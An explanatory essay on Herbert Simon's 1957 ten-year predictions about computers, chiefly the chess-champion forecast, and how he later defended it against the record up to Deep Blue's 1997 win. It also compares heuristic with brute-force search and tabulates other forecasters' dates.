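# How Herbert Simon later defended and revised his 1957–58 ten-year predictions about computers

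## The four predictions and where they stood when the ten years ended

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In November 1957 he told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, write music that critics would value, and change the form of most theories in psychology. The chess prediction is the best remembered. In 1967 the strongest chess program played about as well as an ordinary club member, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon discussed the predictions for the rest of his life, sometimes explaining the miss and sometimes arguing that it had been small. His defenses all refer to the wording of 1957 and to the state of the field when the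 ten years ended.

### Simon and Newell

Simon studied organizations before he turned to computers. He earned a doctorate in political science at Chicago in 1943 and joined the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh in 1949. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he worked on the limits of human rationality in decision-making before he had much contact with computing. He shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Allen Newell in 1975 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978.

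Newell (1927–1992) had studied physics at Stanford and was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with Air Force contracts, when he met Simon in 1952. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) dates Newell's "conversion experience" to a RAND seminar in September 1954. Oliver Selfridge described a running program that learned to recognize letters, and Newell decided on the spot to study human thinking by simulating it. He designed a chess-playing machine, then moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to build one with Simon and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. Chess proved awkward, so the three switched to geometry and then to logic. Their resulting program, the Logic Theorist, worked as a hand simulation by December 1955 and on a computer in the summer of 1956. When Simon made his prediction about chess, the team's one completed success was in logic, and their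 own chess program dates from 1958.

### The talk in Pittsburgh

Simon presented the predictions in a banquet talk in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The journal *Operations Research* printed the talk in January 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, under both Simon's and Newell's names. Simon and Newell (1958) described the content as joint work and cited as precedent Genesis 27:22, in which Jacob's voice goes with Esau's hands.

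Simon's subject was management. In the long extracts that the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces, he separates well-structured problems, which an analyst can state in numbers and solve by a known and feasible procedure, from ill-structured ones. A problem may be ill-structured because its goal is vague, because its variables are words (his example is an executive drafting a sick-leave policy), or because nobody has a workable procedure for it. Most executive decisions are of this kind, and operations research had so far helped production-scheduling clerks more than vice-presidents. Simon thought this was about to change, since researchers had begun to understand how people solve ill-structured problems and to program computers to do the same.

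He warned the audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few". Those he mentioned included Selfridge's letter recognizer, written with G. P. Dinneen, and the Logic Theorist. He also spoke of a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that knew "the rudiments of chess". On the basis of these developments, and of the speed at which research was moving, he offered four predictions:

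1. A digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules of chess competition exclude computers.
2. A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

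Each of the four predictions begins with the words "within ten years", and the sentence before the list sets the same limit. Simon stated only one exception, about the rules of chess competition. In the lead-in, he cited the pace of research as a reason for his confidence, not as a condition of any prediction. Right after the list, he added that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That broader claim has no date and is not one of the four predictions.

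Conversable Economist's quotation of the fourth prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would include nearly any theory a psychologist might write down. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, copied the full sentence from Alan Bundy's web pages to a mailing list. That sentence restricts the statements to ones about computer programs, which makes the prediction much stronger.

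The four predictions also differ in how easily anyone could check them. A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance for judging it true or false. The chess prediction had one, since the chess world recognizes a champion and the title changes hands by known rules. For the other three, Simon did not say who would judge whether a theorem was important, how many critics had to like the music, or how to count theories in psychology to determine what form "most" of them took.

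### Heuristic search and brute-force search

Simon's confidence rested on heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to examine only a few promising possibilities. The standard example is the Logic Theorist, a program designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A computer could apply the rules of inference to the axioms in every possible order until the theorem turned up, but the number of formulas grows too quickly for this to be practical. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem. It looked for a statement from which the theorem would follow, then tried to prove that statement in the same way, and stopped when it reached something already established. Rules of thumb cut down the number of statements worth trying at each step. The method does not guarantee a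 proof, and the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. It found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in the book.

In his memoir of Newell, Simon wrote that discovering a proof is much like discovering anything else, "a process of selective search". This idea led from a logic program to forecasts about chess, music and mathematics in general. If finding proofs, choosing chess moves and composing are all the same kind of activity, success at one is evidence about the others, but if they differ in important ways, the Logic Theorist was evidence about little more than elementary logic.

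The alternative is brute-force search, which examines very many possibilities at high speed with little selection. A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) without any selection means examining about 30⁸ lines of play, or 656 billion. In 1962, Alan Kotok and fellow students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) finished a program that looked equally far ahead but considered only the four most plausible moves at the first half-move, three at the second, two at each of the next two and one at each of the last four. That leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 lines. Such selection greatly reduces the search, but one poor rule of thumb can rule out the best move before the program has examined it.

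Researchers in Simon's tradition saw selectivity as the mark of intelligence. *The Use of Heuristic Programming in Management Science*, a survey of the early literature, explains that heuristic programs were attractive because intelligent problem-solving implies "selective rather than just rapid behavior". Simon's own chess programs followed that principle. The IEEE Computer Society contrasts them with stronger later machines such as Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, which used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. But the chess prediction did not specify a method, so a champion that won by brute force would have satisfied it.

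### The position at the end of 1967

The ten years ended on 14 November 1967 if counted from the banquet, or in January 1968 if counted from publication. The choice of date does not change whether any of the four predictions came true.

**Chess.** The best program of the time was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT with some fifty rules of thumb drawn from his own knowledge of the game. In January 1967 it entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship and scored half a point from five games. The tournament director called it a beginner, "very weak in the endgame", and the magazine *Chess Life* gave its provisional rating as 1239. Its rating rose to 1338 in June and later to 1493, according to the *Chess Life* lists collected in Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017). The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, "the level of a good high-school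 player", while Greenblatt, whom Jonathan Schaeffer quotes in an article for ChessBase, believed that the official figure was 1523. The printed lists are better evidence than Greenblatt's memory 25 years later, but all these ratings are far below the world champion's. The US Chess Federation's international list of June 1967, reprinted in the magazine CHESS (1967), put Tigran Petrosian at 2660.

That is a gap of 1,167 points from Mac Hack's highest listed rating. In the standard modern version of the rating formula, a player who is *D* points weaker than an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, or about one point in 800 games for this gap. The formula is unreliable for gaps this wide, but no reasonable correction would make Mac Hack a contender. Simon's exception did not apply, at least at this level, because organizers let the program into ordinary tournaments. The US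 Chess Federation also made it an honorary member.

Mac Hack was still a large advance on the chess programming Simon could draw on in 1957. Hans Berliner, the world correspondence chess champion from 1965 to 1968, recalled laughing when he first heard the prediction, because the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses even in casual ones. (His recollection, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, misdates the talk to 1956.) By 1967 Greenblatt's work had impressed Berliner so much that he wanted to write a chess program himself.

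**Mathematics.** The Logic Theorist's shorter proof of theorem 2.85 already existed when Simon spoke, and the theorem itself was old. A later candidate came from SAM V, an interactive system. In 1966 it produced a result in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, and a mathematician working with the system saw how to use that result to settle an open conjecture. The result became known as SAM's lemma.

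**Music.** Simon had mentioned one candidate in the talk, the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed in what he believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina. "A competent judge" had told him that the product was "aesthetically interesting". Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used that machine for their *Illiac Suite* for string quartet (1957). Hiller and Robert Baker later wrote the *Computer Cantata* (1963), and the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate a group of pieces that appeared in 1962.

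**Psychology.** The candidates for this prediction were whole theories, several of them from Simon's own group. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a theory should predict how a problem solver performs on a given task and explain which processes produce the performance. The General Problem Solver was a program meant to do this. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and applied an operation known to reduce differences of that sort. Newell and Simon had extracted this procedure from the record of one person thinking aloud over logic problems. Simon also worked with Edward Feigenbaum and others on EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program that simulated how people learn and memorize. These examples don't show how large a share of psychology such theories made up in 1967, which is what the word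 "most" in the prediction depends on.

### The later statements

Simon's public defense of the predictions began within months of their printing and continued until shortly before his death. The main statements are these:

- **1958:** Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had attacked the predictions in the same journal.
- **1991:** Simon published his autobiography, *Models of My Life*.
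- **1991:** He discussed the predictions in a newspaper interview.
- **1994:** He gave an interview to *Omni*, a popular science magazine.
- **1997:** He published an article on Deep Blue after its victory over Kasparov.
- **24 September 1998:** He answered an email from William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo who wanted a citation for the chess prediction. The exchange survives as Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*.

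## The claim that only the date was wrong

The timing defense is the claim that a prediction was right about the event and wrong only about its date. Simon defended his chess prediction this way, most clearly in two interviews in the early 1990s.

Sarah Boxer conducted the earlier interview, a short one, by telephone. It ran in the New York Times of 17 March 1991 beside *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (Turkle, 1991), a review of Simon's autobiography. Simon told Boxer that he still felt good about the prediction: "Only the time frame was a bit short." More than 33 years had passed since the talk, over three times the ten years he had allowed. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, pointed out in the review that a computer was "not yet the world's chess champion".

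Three years later, Doug Stewart interviewed Simon for *Omni* (June 1994) and asked whether he backed down at all on his predictions. Simon said no, but added that on chess he had been "off by a factor of four", since a computer would need 40 years instead of 10. He blamed the delay on a lack of effort in computer chess, which is a separate defense. When Stewart asked whether he ever admitted to being wrong, Simon said he did so all the time, "But on these things I wasn't wrong." Stewart reminded him of the chess prediction, and Simon granted the exception and repeated the factor of four.

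In both interviews Simon was still forecasting, because the chess victory he had predicted had not yet happened. His 1994 forecast was very close. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, six months before the fortieth anniversary of the talk, though Simon had also given other dates over the years.

Neither interview spells out the reasoning, but the defense needs four premises:

1. One can judge the event and the date separately.
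2. The event happened.
3. It happened for the reasons the forecaster gave.
4. An error of date is less serious than an error about the event.

### Separating the event from the date

One reason to separate the date from the rest of the prediction is that much of the argument about artificial intelligence was over what machines could ever do. Turkle wrote that the field's disappointments had led some critics to claim absolute limits on computers. Simon was right to reject the view that no machine could play chess at the highest level, whether the machine arrived in 1967 or in 1997.

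However, the chess prediction went beyond that dispute because Simon gave it a deadline. He had already made the broader point in his undated claim about machines matching the human mind. Without its date, the chess prediction becomes another undated claim, which he could have made in 1957 but chose not to.

Another problem is that a forecast whose date can slide may still come true but can never be proved wrong, because there is always another year to wait. Nothing that had happened by March 1991 could have counted against Simon's remark that the time frame was "a bit short". The *Omni* version could be proved wrong, since it set a deadline of 40 years. If Deep Blue had lost and no other computer had succeeded by the end of 1997, Simon would have been wrong a second time, unless he had extended the deadline again.

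Other researchers also kept moving the date. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, recalled that researchers in the field had promised a chess champion within ten years "almost continuously from about 1960 on". If someone had made this promise every January from 1960, the 28 promises from 1960 to 1987 would have failed, and those from 1988 onward would have come true. A promise repeated like this eventually comes true for any solvable problem, so its eventual success is no evidence that the forecaster understood the problem.

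Some forecasters have grounds for separating a trend from its date because they stated conditions at the outset. Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, questioned the IBM group three weeks after it lost its first match with Kasparov. He asked about a 1990 article by two of its members and two former colleagues, which many readers took to predict that their machine would reach a rating of 3,200 by 1992, far above Kasparov's 2,800. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, conceded that the project had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, who co-wrote the article, replied that the figure came from a graph and that the text had qualified it with words such as "If present trends continue", a kind of qualification that Simon's predictions lacked.

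It is still reasonable to give a forecaster partial credit when a predicted event happens late, provided that the credit shrinks as the delay grows.

### Whether a computer became champion

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their six-game match of May 1997. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), published that August, contains two separate comments on the result, one by the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other by Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. Seirawan had expected an easy win for Kasparov and was stunned, but he thought the human defeat had been inevitable, "Whether the date was 1997 or 2007". His view is close to Simon's, although Seirawan had no ten-year prediction to defend.

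On a strict reading, Deep Blue never became "the world's chess champion". Sullivan noted a few months after the match that no major chess organization had recognized it as a title contest, although most people considered Kasparov the best player in the world. If the rules kept computers out of the title contest, Simon's exception applied, and the prediction was neither right nor wrong. Counting the match as a fulfillment is therefore a mild case of rescoring, or judging a prediction by a test that differs from its original wording. But Simon's exception suggests that he cared more about playing strength than the title, and beating the titleholder is a fair test of strength.

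One could also doubt whether a single match proved that the machine was stronger. Kasparov had won the February 1996 match by 4 points to 2, so he led by 6½ to 5½ over the two matches. Seirawan thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly for the second match and had not understood the machine's weaknesses. These doubts affect only the exact year. As Conversable Economist remarks, computers are now stronger than human players, so the event did happen, and a different result in 1997 would have delayed it by a few years at most.

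### How large the error was

The prediction allowed ten years from 14 November 1957. The event came in May 1997, 29.5 years after the deadline. It took 39.5 years in all, 3.95 times the period allowed, which agrees with Simon's factor of four, or two doublings.

The argument for calling this a lesser error is that dates are very hard to predict, even for experts at short range. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would not be able to challenge the best humans for many years. Deep Blue won the next year, and McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he and many others had been wrong. If a specialist could be too pessimistic by years when the machine had already been built, it may seem forgivable that Simon was too optimistic by a factor of four in 1957, when the best programs could play only rudimentary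 chess.

But the date was the useful part of the prediction for the people who heard it. Simon's audience advised managers, and a manager who expects a technology in 10 years will plan differently from one who expects it in 40. Missed dates also hurt the field. Korf thought the term "artificial intelligence" had become tainted partly because researchers had not delivered on early promises, and his example was the prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

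The factor of four also probably understates Simon's error relative to what he expected. He predicted a champion within ten years, and people who set an outer limit usually expect the event to come sooner.

A simple model shows how much larger it could be. Assume a computer has the same chance *p* of becoming champion each year. The chance of no computer champion after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. A forecaster whose median is ten years thinks success within that time is as likely as not, so (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5. The chance of waiting 40 years or more is then (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. For a forecaster who is 90% sure of success within ten years, (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.1, and the chance of waiting 40 years or more is 0.1⁴ = 0.01%.

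| Confidence in success within ten years | Chance in any one year | Median wait | Chance of waiting 40 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 10 years | 6.25% |
| 75% | 12.9% | 5 years | 0.39% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 3 years | 0.01% |

In the last row, the forecaster's median estimate of the wait is three years, so a 40-year wait is about 13 times as long.

These figures are only illustrative, because Simon stated no probability and the chance of success was not the same every year. If that chance rises as programs improve, as one would expect, a forecaster equally confident of success within ten years should think a 40-year wait even less likely than the table shows.

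Doubt about the difficulty of the problem has the opposite effect. A forecaster might be 90% sure of a theory that a champion will certainly arrive within ten years, and give a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the problem will take at least 40 years. A 40-year wait would then be unlucky but not astonishing. But it could happen only if the theory were wrong, so the forecaster could explain the delay only by giving up the theory. In practice a delay is less conclusive, since funding and hardware matter too, but a very long one does raise the question of whether the forecaster misjudged the problem as well as the date. Conversable Economist takes this view of the 1957 predictions, saying that they are not necessarily incorrect but that many of the problems were harder than Simon and Newell thought.

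### Whether Deep Blue won by the expected method

How Deep Blue won cannot make the chess prediction false, but it does affect how much credit Simon deserves. He presented the prediction as a consequence of a theory, so if a computer became champion for reasons that had little to do with that theory, he was right about the event partly by luck.

Simon told his audience in 1957 that researchers now had "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving". He said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone, because "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them". On this view, existing computers were fast enough, but researchers still had to write the right programs.

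He still held much the same view of chess skill in 1994. As he explained to Stewart, a player with about 20 possible moves, 20 replies to each and 20 answers to each reply must deal with 8,000 positions, which is far too many for a person. Grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, and they manage with so few because they recognize familiar patterns. In experiments with the psychologist Bill Chase, Simon let players look for five seconds at a position from a well-played game. A grandmaster could put 24 or 25 pieces back correctly, while a weekend player managed six or seven. When the same pieces stood at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. The grandmaster's advantage therefore came from knowing chess positions rather than from having a better memory in general.

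MATER, a program Simon wrote with George Baylor in the 1960s, also played a part of chess in this way. It looked for checkmating combinations and examined only powerful moves, never more than 100. According to Simon, it found most of the celebrated combinations in the chess books, some about eight moves deep. That is good evidence that selective search works when there is a forced win to find, but a champion also has to play well in positions without one, which make up most of a game.

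In their half of the 1997 article, under the heading "AI Lessons", Simon and Munakata argued that chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches. IBM had talked almost entirely about the machine's speed, which had doubled during the year, but Simon and Munakata calculated that the doubling could have achieved little.

The calculation depends on the branching factor, the number of continuations a program must follow at each half-move. With a branching factor *b*, a search *d* half-moves deep examines about *b^d* positions. Doubling the number of positions therefore adds log 2 / log *b* half-moves to the depth. Simon and Munakata put Deep Blue's branching factor at four or five, after allowing for the lines the program could skip, so the gain is 0.5 of a half-move if *b* is 4 and 0.43 if *b* is 5. Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched the match agreed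 that the machine played in a qualitatively different way, in particular by adapting its play to the kind of position. Searching half of a half-move deeper is not enough to explain such a change.

Simon and Munakata therefore pointed to three kinds of knowledge that Deep Blue shared with human masters. It had a large library of openings and a way of estimating the value of the positions at the end of its search. It could also recognize types of position and adjust its estimates accordingly, which they considered most important. A bishop, for example, might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

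The machine's designers support part of this account. Slides on the Deep Blue chip from the Hot Chips conference state that "Chip speed is secondary" and list as one aim including every evaluation term from chess books. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote that the team initially emphasized search speed, which suggests that its priorities changed.

Some of the argument is weaker. Simon and Munakata inferred much of Deep Blue's design from its play and its team's public remarks, and they hedged several points with "probably" and "seems". Deep Blue's score had risen by only a point and a half, from 2 out of 6 to 3½ out of 6, and if Seirawan was right that Kasparov prepared poorly, some of that gain did not come from improvements to the machine.

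More seriously, the argument covers only one year. The machine's speed only doubled between the 1996 and 1997 matches, so it is unsurprising that most of the improvement came from elsewhere. But the 1996 machine had already beaten Kasparov in one game and drawn others, and the argument does not explain how a computer had become that strong.

Speed had a great deal to do with it. Simon and Munakata wrote that Deep Blue could examine 1.8 × 10¹⁰ positions in the three minutes available for an average move. That is 100 million positions a second, the figure Campbell had given Horgan in 1996. The Hot Chips slides put the average at 200 million, so Simon and Munakata may have used the older machine's rate. Even at the lower rate, Deep Blue examined 180 million positions for each one a grandmaster considers, if Simon's figure of 100 positions per move is right. In the 1997 article, he and Munakata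 allowed humans up to 1,000 branches, which still leaves a ratio of 18 million to one.

Doubling the number of positions searched adds little depth, but by the same formula, searching 180 million times as many adds between 12 and 14 half-moves, given a branching factor of four or five. Deep Blue would have lost that much depth if it had been limited to the number of positions a human examines. The figure does not measure how much further Deep Blue saw than Kasparov, because people search differently.

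Researchers had seen the value of speed well before Deep Blue. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, describes a playoff in which Belle, a special-purpose chess machine from Bell Laboratories, convincingly beat one of the last programs to rely on selective search. The survey calls this perhaps the best evidence to that point that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and adds that many people in artificial intelligence were slow to accept the idea. One playoff is thin evidence, but experience with Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 computer championship, was similar. It originally discarded some moves in every position, and the time saved was often not worth the risk. Hsu began Deep Thought, Deep Blue's forerunner, partly to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were a thousand times faster.

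When Horgan interviewed members of the Deep Blue team in 1996, Tan told him, "This chess project is not AI," and explained that results had improved once people began to treat chess as a problem of pure computation. The programmer Joseph Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably". The interview took place before the year of work on chess knowledge that impressed Simon and Munakata. However, Campbell, who also took part in it, was one of the two people they cited for the importance of that work. The two positions are compatible, because speed could bring the machine close to Kasparov's level and added knowledge could then carry it past him.

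Seirawan thought that Deep Blue had won "through brute calculating ability", and Hans Berliner agreed. In an appraisal of Simon reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner wrote that Deep Blue did not play "in the style of Cognitive Psychology" and that, after "the success of the brute force method", probably nobody would try to build a program that did. His opinion carries some weight because he had written his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on a program that analyzed chess in the human style, with Simon on his committee. Berliner believed that such a program could not succeed until computers could learn from experience, because no programmer could keep track of all the knowledge it would need.

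Korf offers the best argument that Deep Blue vindicated Simon's tradition. IBM had said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf objected that this was true only if artificial intelligence meant imitating human thought. Deep Blue's main algorithm combined an evaluation function, which uses rules of thumb to estimate how good a position is, with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Both ideas date from the 1950s and grew out of work on games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Newell and Simon were among several researchers who invented alpha-beta independently, which would mean that Simon helped develop part of the method that eventually won.

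Alpha-beta skips only lines that cannot change the program's decision, whereas the heuristic search that Simon described in 1957 discards implausible moves by rule of thumb. Suppose an alpha-beta program has found a move that keeps the game level and is examining a second move. If it finds one reply that wins the program's queen for nothing, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because the opponent would never allow a better result. The program is therefore guaranteed to choose a move as good as the one it would have chosen after examining everything, a guarantee that rules of thumb do not provide.

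Alpha-beta saves a great deal of searching. Tan told Horgan that Deep Blue considered "all possible moves up to 12 ply" (half-moves) and followed some lines further. With thirty legal moves in each position, a complete search to that depth would cover 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, lines of play. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta cuts this to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion, which is less than a tenth of the 18 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, but the margin is wide enough that Deep Blue did not have to guess which moves were plausible in the first 12 half-moves. It used rules of thumb mainly to evaluate positions and to choose which lines to follow beyond that depth.

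In 1994 Simon told Stewart that even the fastest chess computer needed "tremendous selectivity" to avoid looking at 10²⁰ positions. This is true if alpha-beta pruning counts as selectivity, but it does not show that computers needed the kind of selectivity people have. Simon and Munakata did not claim that they did, and wrote that Deep Blue's basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human" and that the machine was still far behind humans in recognizing patterns.

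The 1997 argument therefore supports the reasoning of 1957 on one point, that speed without chess knowledge would not have been enough to beat Kasparov. It gives little support to the idea that a theory of human problem-solving would produce the champion, and none to the assumption that computers were already fast enough. Simon's date was wrong largely because he expected a different method from the one that eventually worked. Campbell remarked in 1996 that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed how many positions a second a machine would need. By Hoane's rule of thumb, that computers double in speed every 18 months, they became about 800,000 times faster in the 29.5 years between Simon's deadline and Deep Blue's victory, through nearly 20 doublings. The estimate is crude, because Deep Blue used hundreds of special chips working in parallel, but it suggests why the method that eventually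 worked could not have produced a champion by 1967.

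## The dates Simon later gave for a computer chess champion

In June 1994, Simon told Stewart that a computer would take 40 years to become champion instead of ten, which puts the event in 1997. This is the only new date from him for which a first-hand source has been found, although a record of another, given between the end of 1967 and that interview, may survive in places such as Pamela McCorduck's and Daniel Crevier's histories of artificial intelligence. Korf's recollection that researchers promised a champion within ten years "almost continuously" concerns the field as a whole and doesn't show that Simon renewed his own promise.

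Simon also discussed computer chess several times without saying when a computer would become champion. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reported a talk in which Simon said that the most powerful programs looked at half a million to a million possibilities before moving. He saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. In 1991 he told Boxer only that his time frame had been "a bit short".

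In February 1996, just after Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue, Simon gave the New York Times a new explanation for his failed prediction. According to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of the story, he said he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would let a computer match people. He was conceding a good deal about the theory behind the prediction. The story reports no new date, although the year he had given Stewart was by then very close. After Deep Blue's victory, Simon and Munakata mentioned neither the 1957 prediction nor the 1994 estimate in their article on the match.

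The figure changed slightly in later accounts. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet (2001) recalled that Simon was quick to describe 30 years rather than 10 as a rather small error factor. This makes the factor three instead of four because it compares the delay, rather than the whole wait, with the ten years he allowed. In a magazine piece that Vox (2003), in *Article*, copied to a chess forum, Simon also says he was "a little too far-sighted with chess" and that the machines of the time were too slow. The date of this remark is unknown. The piece appeared two years after his death, and the magazine assembled its answers from his earlier work.

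### The growth in playing strength from 1967 to 1997

How much credit the 1994 estimate deserves depends on what anyone could have read off the record of chess programs by then. Mac Hack's highest listed rating from its 1967 season was 1493. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, lists the main steps after that:

- **1978:** A program won a game against a master for the first time.
- **1981:** Cray Blitz became the first program with a master's rating, which is 2200 on the US scale.
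- **1988:** Hitech, Hans Berliner's machine at Carnegie Mellon, won a match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker. Deep Thought, built by another group there, beat Bent Larsen, a former world championship candidate, in a tournament game.
- **1997:** Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

If a rating of 2500 represents grandmaster strength and 2800 represents Kasparov's, the best programs gained about 50 rating points a year from 1967 to 1981, 43 a year from 1981 to 1988 and 33 a year from 1988 to 1997. These rates are rough because the machines played different opponents under different rating systems. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found a fairly close average gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also describes mostly regular progress from 1984 to 2018.

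A single idea could still improve programs quickly. Monty Newborn, who helped organize the first tournament for chess programs in 1970, credited iterative deepening with raising them from "weak class A", the level of a good club player, to almost master strength in a year or two. A program using this technique searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and so on. Each search helps it decide which moves to examine first in the next, and good ordering lets alpha-beta skip more of them. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), he listed special-purpose hardware and parallel computing as the steps that followed.

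Newborn also recalled an early sign of problems with selective search. In about 1966 and 1967, a program from a Moscow physics institute played one that John McCarthy had developed from Kotok's work at MIT. The Soviet program relied more on brute force and won clearly. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was writing a chess program himself, thought the American program had filtered out good moves along with the bad. Newborn cautioned that this may not have been the only reason it lost. Still, before his ten years were up, Simon had some evidence against the method he expected to work.

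At the average gain of 37.6 points a year, Mac Hack would have taken 31 years to close its 1,167-point gap to Petrosian, reaching his rating in 1998. It would have reached Kasparov's higher rating of 2800 in 2002. Nobody could have known the average in 1967, when there was hardly any record to measure, but by the 1980s there was enough of one.

### What other forecasters expected

David Levy, a Scottish chess master who won a well-known bet against the programs in 1978, studied this record for years. In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had come close, and how close. He then compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions a machine examines per second and the other from the yearly gain in playing strength.

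Extrapolating from speed requires a rule for converting speed into rating points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates that each tenfold increase in speed adds 242 points, and quotes Deep Blue's designers, who expected about 200. Such forecasts can be badly wrong for very high ratings. As Regan notes, Deep Thought's makers forecast in 1990 that a machine examining a billion positions a second would have a rating of 3400. Deep Blue examined 200 million, a fifth as many, so the 200-point rule lowers the forecast by 140 points, to 3260. Its score of 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated about 2800, corresponds to a rating of roughly 2860. Six games are a small sample, but a machine rated 460 points above Kasparov should have won nearly all of them.

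The other method extends a line through past ratings. Levy tried this in 1986 with ratings from 1967 to 1985, and the line reached world championship level in 1994, three years too early. Jay Whitley summarized this result, from a book by Levy and Newborn, in the online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993).

The same book reported a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. Leaving out those who answered "never", the average date was 2005, and Whitley thought the median was about 2000. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the date on his own graph. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that would eventually win, said 1994.

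Two other forecasts from that time were also too early. Berliner predicted that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a February 1989 newspaper column. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quotes a four-year forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date given | Years ahead | Error |
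|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | 1967 | 10 | 30 years too early |
| 1986 | Levy, from past ratings | 1994 | 8 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Berliner | 1992 | 3 | 5 years too early |
| 1989 | Hsu | 1994 | 5 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 6 | 2 years too early |
| 1989 | Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 11 | 3 years too late |
| 1989 | Survey average | 2005 | 16 | 8 years too late |
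| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | 25 | 17 years too late |
| 1990 | Adams | 1994 | 4 | 3 years too early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 17–27 | 13–23 years too late |
| 1994 | Simon | 1997 | 3 | None |

Hyatt's second forecast is the most surprising, because he wrote Cray Blitz and knew the problem well. He said in the 1993 discussion that he had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough ahead to determine this. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge to beat Kasparov. Other participants gave dates from early 1994 to 2020, and one said a match would never happen because no champion would agree to play.

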